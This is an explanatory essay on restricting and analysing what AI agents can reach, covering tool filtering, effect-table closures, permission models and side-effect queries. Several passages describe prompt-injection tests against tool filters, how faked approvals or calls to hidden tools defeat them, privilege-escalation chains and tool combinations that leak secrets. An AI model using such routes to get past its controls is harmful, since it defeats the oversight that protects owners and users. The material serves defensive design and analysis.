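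Reviewing an agent's proposals takes a person's time, and how much depends on whether checking a proposal is easier than doing the work. The same paper compares two related jobs in software security. The first is reporting a known flaw to the organisation whose software contains it. Most proposed reports need only pass a list of simple rules, such as a limit on how many reports one maintainer receives, so a person handles only the exceptions. The second job is finding out whether a suspected flaw is real. A human expert has to check every case, so agents may save little time, according to the paper. When a proposal does go to a person, the paper's proofs assume that all other activity stops until the person decides, because otherwise the record used for the decision might change in the meantime.

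### Changing the environment

People can also prevent harm by changing the agent's surroundings, without changing the agent, so that the harm cannot happen. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, call this environment shaping. In their example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model leaves out the box's effect on the rug, so it pushes the box over the rug and dirties the rug. A person could remove the rug, move it or cover it with a protective sheet.

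Their algorithm has a robot and a person take turns:

1. The robot plans the best way to do its task and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person estimates the harm. For each available change to the room, the person subtracts the cost of the change from the harm it would prevent.
3. The person provisionally makes the change with the best result, and the robot plans again. If the robot can no longer do its task within an agreed loss of performance, the person reverses the change.
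4. They continue until the harm is tolerable, the changes run out, or none of those left is worth its cost. The room keeps whichever arrangement caused the least harm.

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this in simulation, with a program standing in for the person. In a box-pushing task with 24 possible changes, it took at most five sample runs to find a change that prevented all the harm without altering the robot's plan. In a driving task, the changes included filling potholes and lowering the speed limit near them. The car was allowed to do up to 25% worse at its own task. Ten sample runs were enough to prevent all the harm when the program could evaluate every change, but some harm remained when it could evaluate only four.

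Two of their definitions help show how shaping affects the robot's reach. Shaping is policy-preserving if the robot's plan stays the same. It is robust if the harm stays tolerable under every plan that completes the task within the agreed loss. Moving the rug away from the robot's present route is policy-preserving, but the robot might still cross the rug if it later chose another route. Covering the rug with a sheet is both policy-preserving and robust. Putting something out of reach takes more than robustness, because reach also includes plans that do the task badly. The rug's cleanliness is out of reach only if the sheet would survive anything the robot could do to it.

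Shaping works even when the agent cannot avoid the harm, for instance if the rug covers the whole floor. When shaping preserves the agent's plan, it reduces performance little or not at all. But it requires work from the owner, since somebody must control the room, watch the robot and rearrange things. A permanent change may also get in the way of other tasks or other agents, or create new side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues propose the method only for side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous.

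Shaping requires the person to have noticed the rug, which matters most for a protected list. It usually deals with one known attribute at a time, like adding an entry to the list. Taking away a tool prevents the agent from changing any attribute that only that tool could change, including attributes nobody has thought of.

### Showing the agent only the next tool

An agent rarely needs all its tools at once. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested causal minimal tool filtering, which shows an agent one tool at a time. Each tool's description lists the information it needs and produces. A search program finds the shortest chain of tools that leads from what the agent knows to the user's goal, then shows the agent the first tool in that chain. If the user wants to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 p.m., the agent first sees only the tool that searches the calendar, because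 changing an event requires its identifier. Once the search returns the identifier, the agent sees only the tool that changes events. It never sees the tools that create or delete events.

This way of choosing tools was compared with others on 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files, using four language models and a collection of 100 tools.

| Tools the agent sees | Average number per step | Tasks completed |
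|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 83% |
| The ten that best match the request by keyword | 10 | 72% |
| The five that best match the request by keyword | 5 | 61% |
| Every tool whose required inputs are available | 5.7 | 65% |
| Every tool in the shortest chain | 1.9 | 99% |
| The next tool in the shortest chain | 1 | 99% |

Restricting an agent's tools can therefore make it more or less useful, depending on which tools are removed. The models also processed about 90% less text with the filter.

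These figures overstate the method's benefit. Babu and Iyer built the tools, the simulated results and one correct chain for each task, and an agent that sees only one tool has little to decide except what to enter into it. The 99% result mostly confirms that the tool descriptions were right. Much of the gain came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old and small model, which went from 48% to 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools, so stronger agents may save money without completing more tasks. With real services, tools fail and descriptions contain mistakes, and an agent with one tool then has no alternative. Babu and Iyer suggest adding a few recovery tools, which would again increase what the agent can affect.

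The shortest chain may also include a dangerous tool that nobody has approved yet. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) addresses this with a second filter, risk-aware causal gating. Each tool has a risk level, and each risky tool has a condition that must hold before the agent can see it. For example, the tool that sends email stays hidden until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. If the next tool in the chain lacks approval, the system shows the agent a tool that can obtain it. If no such tool exists, the system withholds the risky tool and asks a person for help.

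They tested both filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the agent will read. There were 80 tasks, with three versions of the attack on each. With the first filter, each of the seven language models called a dangerous tool in 25% of the attacks. With the second, none of them ever did. The 25% rate was the same for every model because of the test's design, which put a shortcut through a dangerous tool in 20 of the 80 tasks. A simple program that followed every injected instruction it could had the same rates, 25% and 0%, and every attack on it succeeded when it could see all the tools. The experiment confirms that an agent cannot call a tool that the system withholds, but it gives little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed in a real office.

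This protection works only if the system refuses calls to hidden tools, because an agent can still call a tool by name when it isn't listed. The attacker must also be unable to fake an approval. When Iyer and Babu let the injected text set the approval, the attack success rate returned to 25%.

The search for a chain also penalizes risk, and the penalty has to be large enough. With a penalty of 0.5, the search kept choosing the dangerous shortcut and the filter kept blocking it, so half of the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed. With a penalty of 2, all of these tasks succeeded.

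Neither filter limits what the agent enters into a tool it is allowed to use. An agent that may change events can move any event to any time, so parameter limits are still necessary. The filters also reduce the agent's reach less than they reduce the number of visible tools, because reach covers sequences of actions. A tool that will appear at the fourth step is within reach from the beginning. Still, the filters give the agent a smaller reach for each task. An agent moving a dentist appointment cannot delete one, so the protected list for that task can leave deletion out. A single list for all tasks has to cover everything any of the chains can change.

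### Giving each agent a footprint of fields

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* divides permissions by data instead of by tool. The designer lists the fields that each process in a job has to read or write, which the paper calls the process's footprint. Processes with similar footprints go to the same agent, whose own footprint combines theirs. Every field has a declared type, such as a number or a date. The agent sees only the fields in its footprint and can only propose changes. A central program calculates what the full record would look like after the change and checks the result against rules that must always hold. It then accepts the change, rejects it or passes it to a person.

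The paper proves that if two versions of the record agree on an agent's footprint, the agent responds to both the same way, as long as it also gets the same answers from language models and other outside sources. This limits what the agent can steer, because it cannot adapt its proposals to facts it does not have.

The proof does not show that an accepted change affects only the proposing agent's footprint. The rules test only the resulting record, not how it differs from the earlier one or which agent proposed the change. If a bug makes a billing action also alter a clinical field, the change goes through unless the new record breaks a rule. To make footprints limit what an agent can affect, a designer needs to add a check that compares the record before and after each change and rejects any difference outside the proposing agent's footprint.

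Narrow footprints can also leave an agent without information it needs. In the paper's example, a public health programme in Arizona limits how many detailed drug tests it will pay for based on how long ago the patient last tested positive. A patient who has been clean for more than 90 days has a negative detailed test on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper test detects opioids, and the clinic orders another detailed test to confirm the result. An agent that sees only past bills would approve the order, since the patient was entitled to three tests in 90 days. But the new positive result has moved the patient to a category that allows one test every seven days, so the health programme will not pay for a second test after three days. Only a program that sees both the clinical and the billing fields can catch this, so the central program has to see more than any of the agents.

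### When to forbid an activity

A designer could also leave an activity open and try to motivate the agent to behave well. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, worked out when an employer should instead forbid a worker's outside activities. In their model, each unit of effort the worker puts into the employer's task is worth p to the employer. The employer sees only a noisy measure of that effort and pays α for each measured unit. The employer cannot measure outside activities and can only allow or forbid each one. The worker gets a benefit v_k(t_k) from spending t_k units of effort on outside activity k, and each additional unit adds less.

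1. The worker increases total effort until one more unit would cost the worker α. Within that total, the worker puts effort into each allowed outside activity until one more unit there would be worth only α. As long as some effort still goes into the employer's task, α alone determines both the total and every t_k.
2. If the employer forbids activity k, the total therefore stays the same, and t_k units of effort move to the employer's task, where they are worth p × t_k.
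3. The worker loses the benefit v_k(t_k). This matters to the employer too, because a worker who loses it will want higher pay.

The employer should therefore allow activity k exactly when

v_k(t_k(α)) > p × t_k(α).

Suppose p is 1 and a worker who spends t units of effort on some outside activity gets a benefit of 2√t. If α is 0.8, the worker spends about 1.56 units on it and gets a benefit of 2.5. The employer's task loses 1.56, which is less than the benefit, so the employer should allow the activity. If α is 0.4, the worker spends 6.25 units on it for a benefit of 5. The task now loses more than the worker gains, so the employer should forbid it. Whether the employer should allow the same activity therefore depends on how strongly the employer rewards the main task.

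The employer could draw effort back by raising α, but because the measure is noisy, higher pay per unit makes the worker's income depend more on luck. A cautious worker wants compensation for that risk. The noisier the measure, the lower the best α and the more activities the employer should forbid. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that bans can substitute for performance pay where performance is hard to measure.

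Only part of this applies to AI agents, because they need no wages and no compensation for bad luck. First, a designer who can only allow or forbid something should judge it by all the use the agent would make of it. A tool may be very useful the first time and do net harm by the hundredth. Second, a ban is most attractive where the designer cannot measure the agent's conduct well enough to reward it, and when the objective is incomplete, there is usually much the designer cannot measure.

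### Weighing lost usefulness against a shorter list

Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate how much a restriction reduces an agent's performance by comparing the best expected performance with and without the actions that cause harm. The difference is the smallest loss that avoids the harm, and it is infinite if the task is impossible without those actions. In their test problems where the agent could avoid the harm, the loss was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. The same calculation works for any restriction, even if nobody knows whether the actions it removes are harmful.

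The shop could estimate its loss from the restrictions by running the agent on old requests. Suppose it gets 100 requests a month, and the agent could settle 95 with the three original accounts but only 70 with the narrow tools, the cap, the fixed messages and the budget. If each of the 25 requests it can no longer settle costs £8 of staff time, the restrictions cost £200 a month. In return, the agent can directly change only who gets a refund, how large it is, and which of 20 messages each customer receives and how often. Somebody could check a protected list against those effects in an afternoon, which would be impossible for an agent that can write anything to anyone.

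The shop can then test what it would gain by relaxing each restriction. Suppose that raising the cap to £100 would let the agent settle four more requests, and letting it write its own messages would let it settle 15 more. The shop should still raise the cap first. A higher cap adds no new attribute to the agent's reach, because the agent could already issue refunds, and the monthly budget still limits the total. Letting the agent write its own messages adds whatever a customer might believe or do after reading them, which may be impossible to list. The shop may well decide that having a list it can check is worth the £120 a month it would spend answering the other 15 customers itself.

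That decision may not last. Stix and colleagues expect the economic and strategic rewards for giving AI systems broad affordances and permissions to grow as the systems become more capable. For the shop, an agent that writes better messages makes the same £120 look like a worse bargain, but it is no easier to list what customers might do after reading them.

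## Working out which attributes the permitted actions can reach

After someone restricts an agent's tools, they still have to find out what the agent can change with the remaining ones. The direct effects are usually easy to list, but indirect effects are easier to miss because changing one attribute can change another, and using one tool can make it possible to use another.

Working out which attributes the agent can reach requires two records. An effect table lists each action's preconditions and the attributes it changes. Environment rules list which changes cause others without further action by the agent. Applying the table and the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears produces a set of attributes called the closure. If both records are correct, the closure contains every attribute the agent can reach.

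### The refund agent's table and rules

Suppose the shop now gives its agent three tools. One cancels an order, one refunds a cancelled order, and one sends the customer a template message that the agent cannot reword. The owner considers twelve attributes: the order's status, the refund total, the customer's beliefs, stock, the ledger, reviews, staff workload, the delivery address, prices, other customers' records, the server configuration and the agent's own permissions.

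| Tool | What it needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel an order | an open order | order status |
| Refund an order | a cancelled order | refund total |
| Send a template message | a customer to write to | customer's beliefs |

As with permissions, the middle column should list only requirements that the software enforces. If only the agent's instructions limited the refund tool to cancelled orders, its row would have to list "any order".

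Tables like this go back to STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. The tool filter that Babu and Iyer tested also relies on them. A filter that only has to find a route to the user's goal can work well with a table that leaves out side effects, but a table for computing reach must list every attribute the tool changes, including side effects. It must also list any information the tool supplies that another tool may need, such as a password.

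The shop then writes its environment rules:

- A change in order status changes the stock, because the warehouse puts the goods back on the shelf.
- A change in the refund total changes the ledger.
- A change in the customer's beliefs can change the reviews and the staff's workload, because the customer may post a complaint or phone the shop.

These rules describe what can happen, even if it rarely does. Most customers who receive a confusing message never write a review, but the agent can still affect the reviews by sending a confusing message.

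### Computing the closure

The shop starts with the conditions that hold before the agent acts. There are open orders and customers to write to, but suppose nobody has cancelled an order yet. In each round, the shop finds every tool and rule whose requirements it can already meet, and adds the attributes they change to the list of those the agent can reach.

| Round | Attributes added | Total |
|---|---|---|
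| 1 | order status, customer's beliefs | 2 |
| 2 | refund total, stock, reviews, staff workload | 6 |
| 3 | ledger | 7 |
| 4 | none | 7 |

The refund tool cannot run in the first round because there is no cancelled order. Once the agent can change the order status, it can cancel an order, so the refund total enters the closure in the second round and the ledger in the third. The closure therefore contains 7 of the 12 attributes, although the tools' descriptions mention only order status, refunds and what the customer hears. The agent cannot reach the delivery address, prices, other customers' records, the server configuration or its own permissions.

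Two simplifications shorten the procedure without leaving out any reachable attribute. First, the shop assumes that an attribute in the closure can take any value, so any need that refers to it counts as met. Second, the shop treats a condition as met if other people may bring it about within the horizon. For example, if customers can cancel their own orders, the refund tool is available from the start, and the closure then takes two rounds but contains the same seven attributes.

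Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the general calculation. Each tool or rule is a pair (S, G), where S contains everything it needs and G everything it produces. Starting from a set C₀ of initial conditions, each round computes

C_{i+1} = C_i ∪ ⋃{G : (S, G) is a tool or rule with S ⊆ C_i}.

Every round before the last adds at least one item, so with n items in total, at most n rounds can add anything. A computer can keep a counter for each row of how many needs are still missing, and lower it whenever one of them is added, instead of rereading the whole table each round. The row takes effect when its counter reaches zero. For m rows with at most k needs each, the work is at most proportional to n + mk, so a table with thousands of rows is easy to process.

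*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves that this calculation is the same as running a program in a simple form of Datalog, a database query language. Methods for Datalog can therefore update the answer when the table changes, without starting again, and can record which starting conditions led to each result. If the shop treats having a tool as a starting condition, it can see that the agent can reach the ledger only because it has both the cancel tool and the refund tool. Taking away either tool removes the ledger from the closure, provided that nobody else cancels orders.

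### Tools that matter only together

The shop could give the cancel tool to one agent and the refund tool to another. On its own, the first agent can reach the order status and the stock, while the second can reach nothing because it never has a cancelled order to refund. Together they can also reach the refund total and the ledger. Combining two separately computed closures would miss those last two, so the shop has to compute one closure from both agents' tools.

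Spera proves that this problem arises only when some step needs at least two things at once. If each step needed only one, one member of the pair could already reach everything the two could reach together. Steps that need two or more things are common. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik observe in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* that attackers also typically break into computer networks by combining weaknesses.

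Another of Spera's theorems, that the closure grows by less and less as a system acquires more capabilities, is wrong. Spera's own smallest example is a counterexample, in which two harmless capabilities jointly produce a forbidden third. Adding the second capability to an empty system enlarges the closure by one item, the capability itself. Adding it to a system that already has the first enlarges the closure by two, the capability itself and the forbidden one. Relying on the theorem is therefore risky, because an eleventh tool may greatly extend an agent's reach even if the first ten barely did.

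### Why ignoring what actions undo is safe

Real actions also undo things. A cancelled order is no longer open, and a refund uses up part of the budget. The closure leaves out these effects and only adds items, so it can contain attributes that the agent could never change in practice. As long as the table and rules are right, it includes every attribute the agent can change.

1. Suppose that some real sequence of events, started by the agent, changes an attribute outside the closure. Call the first such attribute v.
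2. A tool or an environment rule changed v. At that moment, the situation met everything this tool or rule needed.
3. Before that moment, the agent had changed only attributes inside the closure. Each need was therefore either among the starting conditions or referred to an attribute in the closure, which the procedure allows to take any value.
4. The procedure would have applied the same tool or rule and added v. So v was in the closure after all.

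Planning researchers call this simplification the delete relaxation. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (Hoffmann, 2011) describes an action by its preconditions, the facts it makes true, and the facts it makes false (its delete list). The relaxation empties every delete list. Any plan that works in the real problem still works in the relaxed one, because at each step the relaxed world contains every fact that the real one does. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the real one therefore has none either. This is the important result for a protected list, although Hoffmann's planner uses relaxed plans mainly to estimate how far it is from a goal.

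The reverse doesn't hold, because relaxed plans can take short-cuts that fail in reality. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) gives examples. In one, a vehicle never runs out of fuel because driving doesn't use any. In another, a puzzle about stacking blocks, a block can be placed on another while the lower block's top stays free for a third.

The same kind of error can occur with the refund agent. Suppose the shop adds a tool that changes an order's delivery address only if the order is open and has already been refunded. The agent can never use this tool, because an order must be cancelled before a refund and nobody can reopen it afterwards. In the closure, however, the order counts as both open and cancelled, so the delivery address becomes the eighth attribute. The shop could remove this false alarm by recording which pairs of conditions can hold together, but that takes more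 work, since twelve conditions already make 66 pairs.

Spera's papers also prove that a plan for reaching a goal exists exactly when the closure contains that goal. This stronger result depends on the assumption, stated in *Safety as Computation* (2026), that within a planning horizon the system never loses a capability it has gained. If actions can remove capabilities, a goal outside the closure is still impossible to reach, but a goal inside it may be impossible too.

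Ignoring decreases in a number can be unsafe, because a goal that a real plan could reach may look impossible. In Hoffmann's example, a number x starts at zero and the goal is to make it negative. In the shop, a supplier might send more goods when stock falls below five, and a procedure that ignored falling stock would miss the delivery. Hoffmann therefore ignores decreases only where a higher number never makes anything harder, and converts some other problems into that form. Letting every attribute in the closure take any value avoids this problem, because the stock can then be as low as any rule requires.

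### Filling in the effect table from code

All these results are about the table, and a tool's description is a poor source for filling it in. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found mismatches between the description and the code of AI tools in 10% to 13% of cases. In one of the paper's examples, a language model chooses a tool using only its description, which says that it returns a weather forecast. The tool does return one, but it also reads a file of passwords and sends the contents to an outside server.

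The ACaM system uses source code to work out what an agent's tools can do. In one example, a tool fetches news and keeps its access key in memory that the tools share. A second tool sends the contents of that memory to a server that stores the user's preferences. Each tool looks harmless on its own, but together they send the key to a server that doesn't need it.

ACaM finds such a chain in stages. An ordinary program analysis first traces how data moves through the code. A language model then answers questions that the structure of the code cannot settle, such as whether a condition checks a user's privileges, but it cannot overrule the program analysis's findings. When the answer for one tool depends on another, ACaM records the condition, for example that the second tool leaks a secret if the first puts one in the shared memory. It then goes through these conditions in rounds until a round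 changes nothing.

ACaM marks anything it cannot resolve as "unknown", never as "safe". An effect table should likewise treat an unknown effect as possible.

Santra and colleagues tested ACaM on 24 agents that they had labelled by hand, including 14 versions in which they had planted leaks. It scored 98.3% on a measure that counts both missed and false properties. It scored 0.980 at reconstructing the planted leaks, compared with 0.903 for the best method that used only a language model and at most 0.342 for methods that used only program analysis. These results cover Python code that was not written to evade analysis. ACaM cannot analyze a remote service whose code is unavailable. Its fixed list of properties covers things such as secrets, files and network connections, so the shop would still have to write the rule that a message can lead to a bad review.

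Another way to fill in the table is to watch the tools run. *Contract2Tool* (2026) describes a system that infers needs and effects from documentation and from records of earlier runs, which can contain changes that the documentation omits. Babu and Iyer's filter led to success on 98.0% of tasks with the inferred tables and 99.0% with correct ones. This result is encouraging for choosing tools, but it is weak evidence about reach, because an agent can complete its task even if the table omits a side effect, and one missing effect can make the closure too small.

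### How far and how soon

The closure includes effects of any size at any time, but an agent's reach includes only changes of more than a threshold e within a horizon T, so the closure may be much larger. The shop needs numbers for the size and timing of effects to work out which attributes in the closure are within reach.

Take four quantities that change in daily steps. Each day t, the agent chooses an input u(t) between −1 and 1, and

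x₁(t+1) = u(t),
x₂(t+1) = x₁(t),
x₃(t+1) = x₂(t),
x₄(t+1) = x₄(t).

For example, x₁ could measure how many more or fewer messages than usual the agent sends, x₂ the replies the next day, x₃ the staff's overtime the day after that, and x₄ their long-term goodwill towards the shop. So far, nothing the agent does affects x₄.

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has a standard test for this called the Kalman rank test. We write the four equations as x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where A and B are matrices, and place B, AB, A²B and A³B side by side to form a new matrix. Its columns give the effect of one unit of input after one, two, three and four steps. Here the input appears in x₁, then x₂, then x₃, and then disappears. Three of the columns are independent, so the matrix has rank 3 and the agent can steer three of the four quantities.

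Now suppose that overtime slightly affects goodwill:

x₄(t+1) = x₄(t) + 0.01x₃(t).

The last column now contains 0.01 instead of zero, and the rank rises to 4. It would also be 4 if the coupling were a billionth, because the rank counts the independent directions in which the agent can push the system, regardless of how far. This count can differ from the number of attributes within reach. If one input moved two quantities by the same amount, the rank would be 1 although both could change. The input can affect a particular quantity if and only if that quantity's row in the matrix has a nonzero entry.

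The size of the effect depends on the horizon. An input takes three steps to reach x₃ and one more to affect x₄. After T steps, x₄ has received T − 3 contributions of at most 0.01 each, so for T ≥ 3,

|change in x₄| ≤ 0.01(T − 3).

The agent achieves this maximum by choosing u = 1 at every step, which moves x₄ by 0.07 after 10 steps and by 9.97 after 1,000. If e is 1, the agent cannot reach x₄ within 103 steps but can over any longer horizon.

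The results depend heavily on x₄ retaining whatever is added to it. The next table compares this case with one in which x₄ loses a tenth of its value at each step and one in which it grows by a twentieth at each step.

| Steps | x₄ persists | x₄ fades by 10% a step | x₄ grows by 5% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 22.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 0.10 | about 3 × 10²⁰ |

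If the effect fades, x₄ never moves by more than 0.1, and with e at 1 it stays out of reach forever. If the effect compounds, even a tiny coupling matters eventually, although a real quantity would hit some limit long before reaching the last figure. The three cases look almost alike after ten steps, so the shop could not tell from a short trial which one it had.

The shop's monthly refund budget is like the case in which the effect persists. The budget keeps the ledger out of reach for one month, but over a year the agent can change the ledger by £24,000. The shop may therefore remove an attribute from the closure on the grounds that its change is small only after adding up the largest possible change over the whole horizon and through every route to that attribute.

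### When the agent can change permissions

The agent's own permissions are a special attribute because changing them changes the effect table. The refund agent cannot change its own permissions, but an agent that manages accounts might be able to. If so, its owner needs to know which rights it could eventually obtain.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might have rights over. Each cell lists the rights that the user or program in that row has over the thing in that column. A command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of steps that can add or delete rights and create or destroy users and files. The three researchers asked whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

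They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system of commands. To prove it, they built a permission system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

1. Each cell of the tape is a user who owns the user representing the next cell. Ownership keeps the cells in order.
2. A user's rights over itself record the symbol in that cell. One extra right marks the cell the machine is reading and the state it is in.
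3. Each move of the machine is a command that checks the current state and symbol, deletes them and adds the new ones. When the machine needs more tape, the command creates another user.
4. The table gains the right that stands for the machine's final state exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always predict this would solve a problem that no algorithm can solve.

Restricting the commands can make the question answerable. If each command carries out only one step, an algorithm can answer it. The proof begins by ignoring every deletion, because commands check only that rights are present, so deleting a right never helps to obtain another. The same reasoning applies in planning. But such systems are too simple to be realistic, since no command can both create a file and make somebody its owner. If commands can carry out several steps but cannot create anything,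 an algorithm still exists, but it may be far too slow on large systems.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* cites a later proof by Harrison and Ruzzo that the question remains unanswerable in general even when commands never delete or destroy anything. It becomes answerable if each command also checks at most one right. Small changes to the question matter a great deal, and people have made mistakes about them. According to *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), Tripunitara and Li later corrected errors in widely circulated proofs.

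The closure calculation for the refund agent always finishes because there are only twelve attributes and no tool can create another. If an agent can create accounts, its owner can keep the list finite by treating all new accounts as one attribute with every right that any of them could have. The calculation will then finish, though it may overstate what the agent can do.

An owner can also choose a permission system that is easy to analyse. Bishop describes the take-grant model, in which a diagram with arrows between users and files shows who has which rights. Anyone with a "take" right over an account can copy that account's rights, and anyone with a "grant" right over an account can pass their own rights to it. Suppose an agent has a take right over the ordering system's account, which has a take right over the manager's account, and the manager's account can change prices. The agent can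 copy the ordering system's take right over the manager's account, then use it to copy the right to change prices. An algorithm can check whether such a transfer is possible, and its running time is proportional to the size of the diagram, even though users can create unlimited new accounts.

Harrison and colleagues caution that their negative result does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, or from finding an algorithm that decides safety for a useful class of systems. They compare the problem to checking grammars for ambiguity. No algorithm can do this for every grammar, but most programming languages have grammars simple enough to pass a test that guarantees they are unambiguous. Bishop adds that a proof that a model is secure applies to a real system only if the system implements the model correctly.

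### The halting-problem objection

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to permissions for language-model agents in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. They argue that nobody can determine an agent's risk in advance because an agent can carry out any computation. Their proof assumes a perfect checker that can tell whether any given agent will ever break its permissions. They then imagine an agent instructed to simulate some Turing machine and to delete the computer's root folder if the machine stops. To judge this agent, the checker would have to determine whether the machine ever stops, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm can solve that in general.

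Reach depends on what the agent could do if it chose the worst possible actions, while the proof is about predicting what it will do. If the agent's login cannot delete the root folder, the folder is out of reach whether or not the machine stops. If the login can delete it, the closure includes the folder, and there is no need to simulate the machine. If the machine never stops, the closure is larger than necessary, which is a safe error because it only adds to what is protected.

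Shi and colleagues also point out that an agent with permission to read email might use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links. They are right that we can't tell from the permission which it will do. We can fill in an effect table without knowing, because the table only has to record that reading email can give the agent reset links. If another tool lets the agent open links, the closure also includes whatever the agent could change through the accounts it resets.

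*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) recommends this approach, which programmers call over-approximation. An analyser considers a set of situations that includes every one that could occur, and warns if any of them is bad. In the paper's example, an agent should be able to issue a refund only after the workflow has confirmed that the order exists, the customer has returned the goods and the amount is allowed. If the analyser finds a path to the refund tool that skips one of these checks, it warns that the setup permits a bad refund, even if the agent never makes one.

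They also note that an agent can rewrite its own plans, instructions and code while it runs. The closure already allows for new plans, because it assumes the agent may call its tools in any order. New code is harder to allow for. If the agent can run code it writes, as it could if the shop gave it a command line, the effect table needs a row for everything that code could do.

### The price in false alarms

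An analysis that always errs on the side of caution can become useless. Suppose an employee adds a rule that overworked staff make mistakes when they update the shop's records. Staff workload is already in the closure, so the rule adds the delivery address, prices and other customers' records. The agent now appears to reach 10 of the 12 attributes. Every chain is possible, but the shop has almost lost the benefit of restricting the tools.

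Even genuine warnings take time to review. When Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 real agents with an average of about six tools each, it found roughly 1,800 vulnerable paths of medium to high impact, or about 42 per agent, which a second AI agent confirmed. The researchers confirmed another 123 paths that could expose passwords or let someone run code, and built working attacks for ten of the most serious findings. A path in the code isn't necessarily exploitable, so someone has to decide which paths matter.

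The shop can reduce false alarms by having the software enforce a condition that people had only assumed. Barke and Murali describe a monitor that checks each call while the agent works. When their example agent tries to refund $127 for goods the customer has not returned, the monitor blocks the call and the agent asks for confirmation of the return. With such a monitor, the shop can add "returned goods" to what the refund tool needs, and the closure no longer has to include anything that depends on refunding goods the customer still has.

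The shop can also measure a weak link. Suppose the agent's messages can cause at most ten extra phone calls a day, and staff make one extra mistake in the records for every 5,000 calls. If the shop's threshold is an average of 0.1 extra mistakes, it can drop the employee's rule for a horizon of 30 days, when 300 calls would cause 0.06 mistakes. Over a year, 3,650 calls would cause 0.73 mistakes, so the shop has to keep the rule.

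## Turning the reachable attributes into a protected list

The refund agent can reach seven of the shop's twelve attributes. Its objective is to settle refund requests correctly, which covers the order status and the refund total. The owner must either put each of the other five reachable attributes on the protected list or declare it free, meaning the agent may change it.

Protecting all five attributes would stop the agent from using any of its tools, since each tool changes at least one of them. The owner has to decide for each attribute whether to protect it.

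| Attribute | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stock | free | it changes only when an order's status does, which the objective covers |
| Ledger | free | it only records refunds, which the objective covers |
| Customer's beliefs | protect in part | customers need to hear the decision, but nothing false |
| Reviews | protect through the messages | they change only through what customers believe |
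| Staff workload | protect through the messages | it changes only through what customers believe |

The owner replaces "customer's beliefs" with two narrower attributes: whether the agent has told the customer anything false, and how many messages it has sent about each decision. The list forbids the first from changing and caps the second at one. These entries also protect the reviews and the staff from the effects of false or repeated messages. A customer may still post an angry review after one true message about a correct refusal. If the owner cannot accept that, the list is incomplete as long as the agent has the message tool.

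Deciding whether to protect each of five attributes takes a few minutes, but an agent that can reach 500 attributes would require 500 such decisions. Some matter much more than others, because the agent has no use for most of the changes it could make.

### Free, locked and unknown attributes

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works out which questions an agent needs to ask. It sorts attributes, which it calls features, into three sets. The agent knows it may change the free features and must not change the locked ones. It doesn't know whether it may change the unknown ones, and it treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. The paper assumes that the agent's knowledge may be incomplete but is never wrong.

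In the paper's example, a robot in a house has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. Its own position and the switch are free. The unknown attributes are a carpet, three boxes (b1, b2 and b3) and three doors (d1, d2 and d3), of which only d1 is open. The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. The robot could instead go in through d1 and open d2, after moving b1 or b2 out of the way or walking around all the boxes. The user knows which boxes hold something fragile, but the robot does not.

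A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action in every state, and a safely optimal policy is the best one that never changes a locked or unknown attribute. Zhang and colleagues find it with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less by a factor γ per step, and let r(s, a) be the reward for doing so. The program chooses values of x, none of them negative, to maximise

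Σ x(s, a) r(s, a).

For every state s′, the values must satisfy

Σ_{a′} x(s′, a′) = γ Σ_{s,a} x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) + δ(s′, s₀).

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and δ is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise. The equation requires the robot to act in each state as often as it arrives there, counting the start as an arrival. The safety rule adds the constraint that x(s, a) = 0 for every state s in which a locked or unknown attribute differs from its initial value.

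Suppose each minute carries a penalty of one unit, γ is 1, and the robot needs 5 minutes to cross the carpet or 8 minutes to go through d2 after moving b1. If both routes are allowed, the program's solution is to cross the carpet. If the carpet is locked, x must be zero in every state where the carpet is dirty, so the solution is to go through d2. The robot also may not dirty the carpet and clean it afterwards, because it would pass through a forbidden state.

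The program always finds a safely optimal policy if one exists, but it can be very slow because it needs a separate state for every combination of attribute values. If the seven unknown attributes have two values each, there are 128 combinations for every position of the robot.

### Finding the relevant attributes

Zhang and colleagues call a robot's policy dominating if it is optimal under some set of answers from the user. An unknown attribute is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it.

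One could find them by solving the linear program for all 128 ways of locking some of the seven attributes and freeing the rest. Their algorithm, DomPolicies, avoids most of that work:

1. Start with an empty set of relevant attributes.
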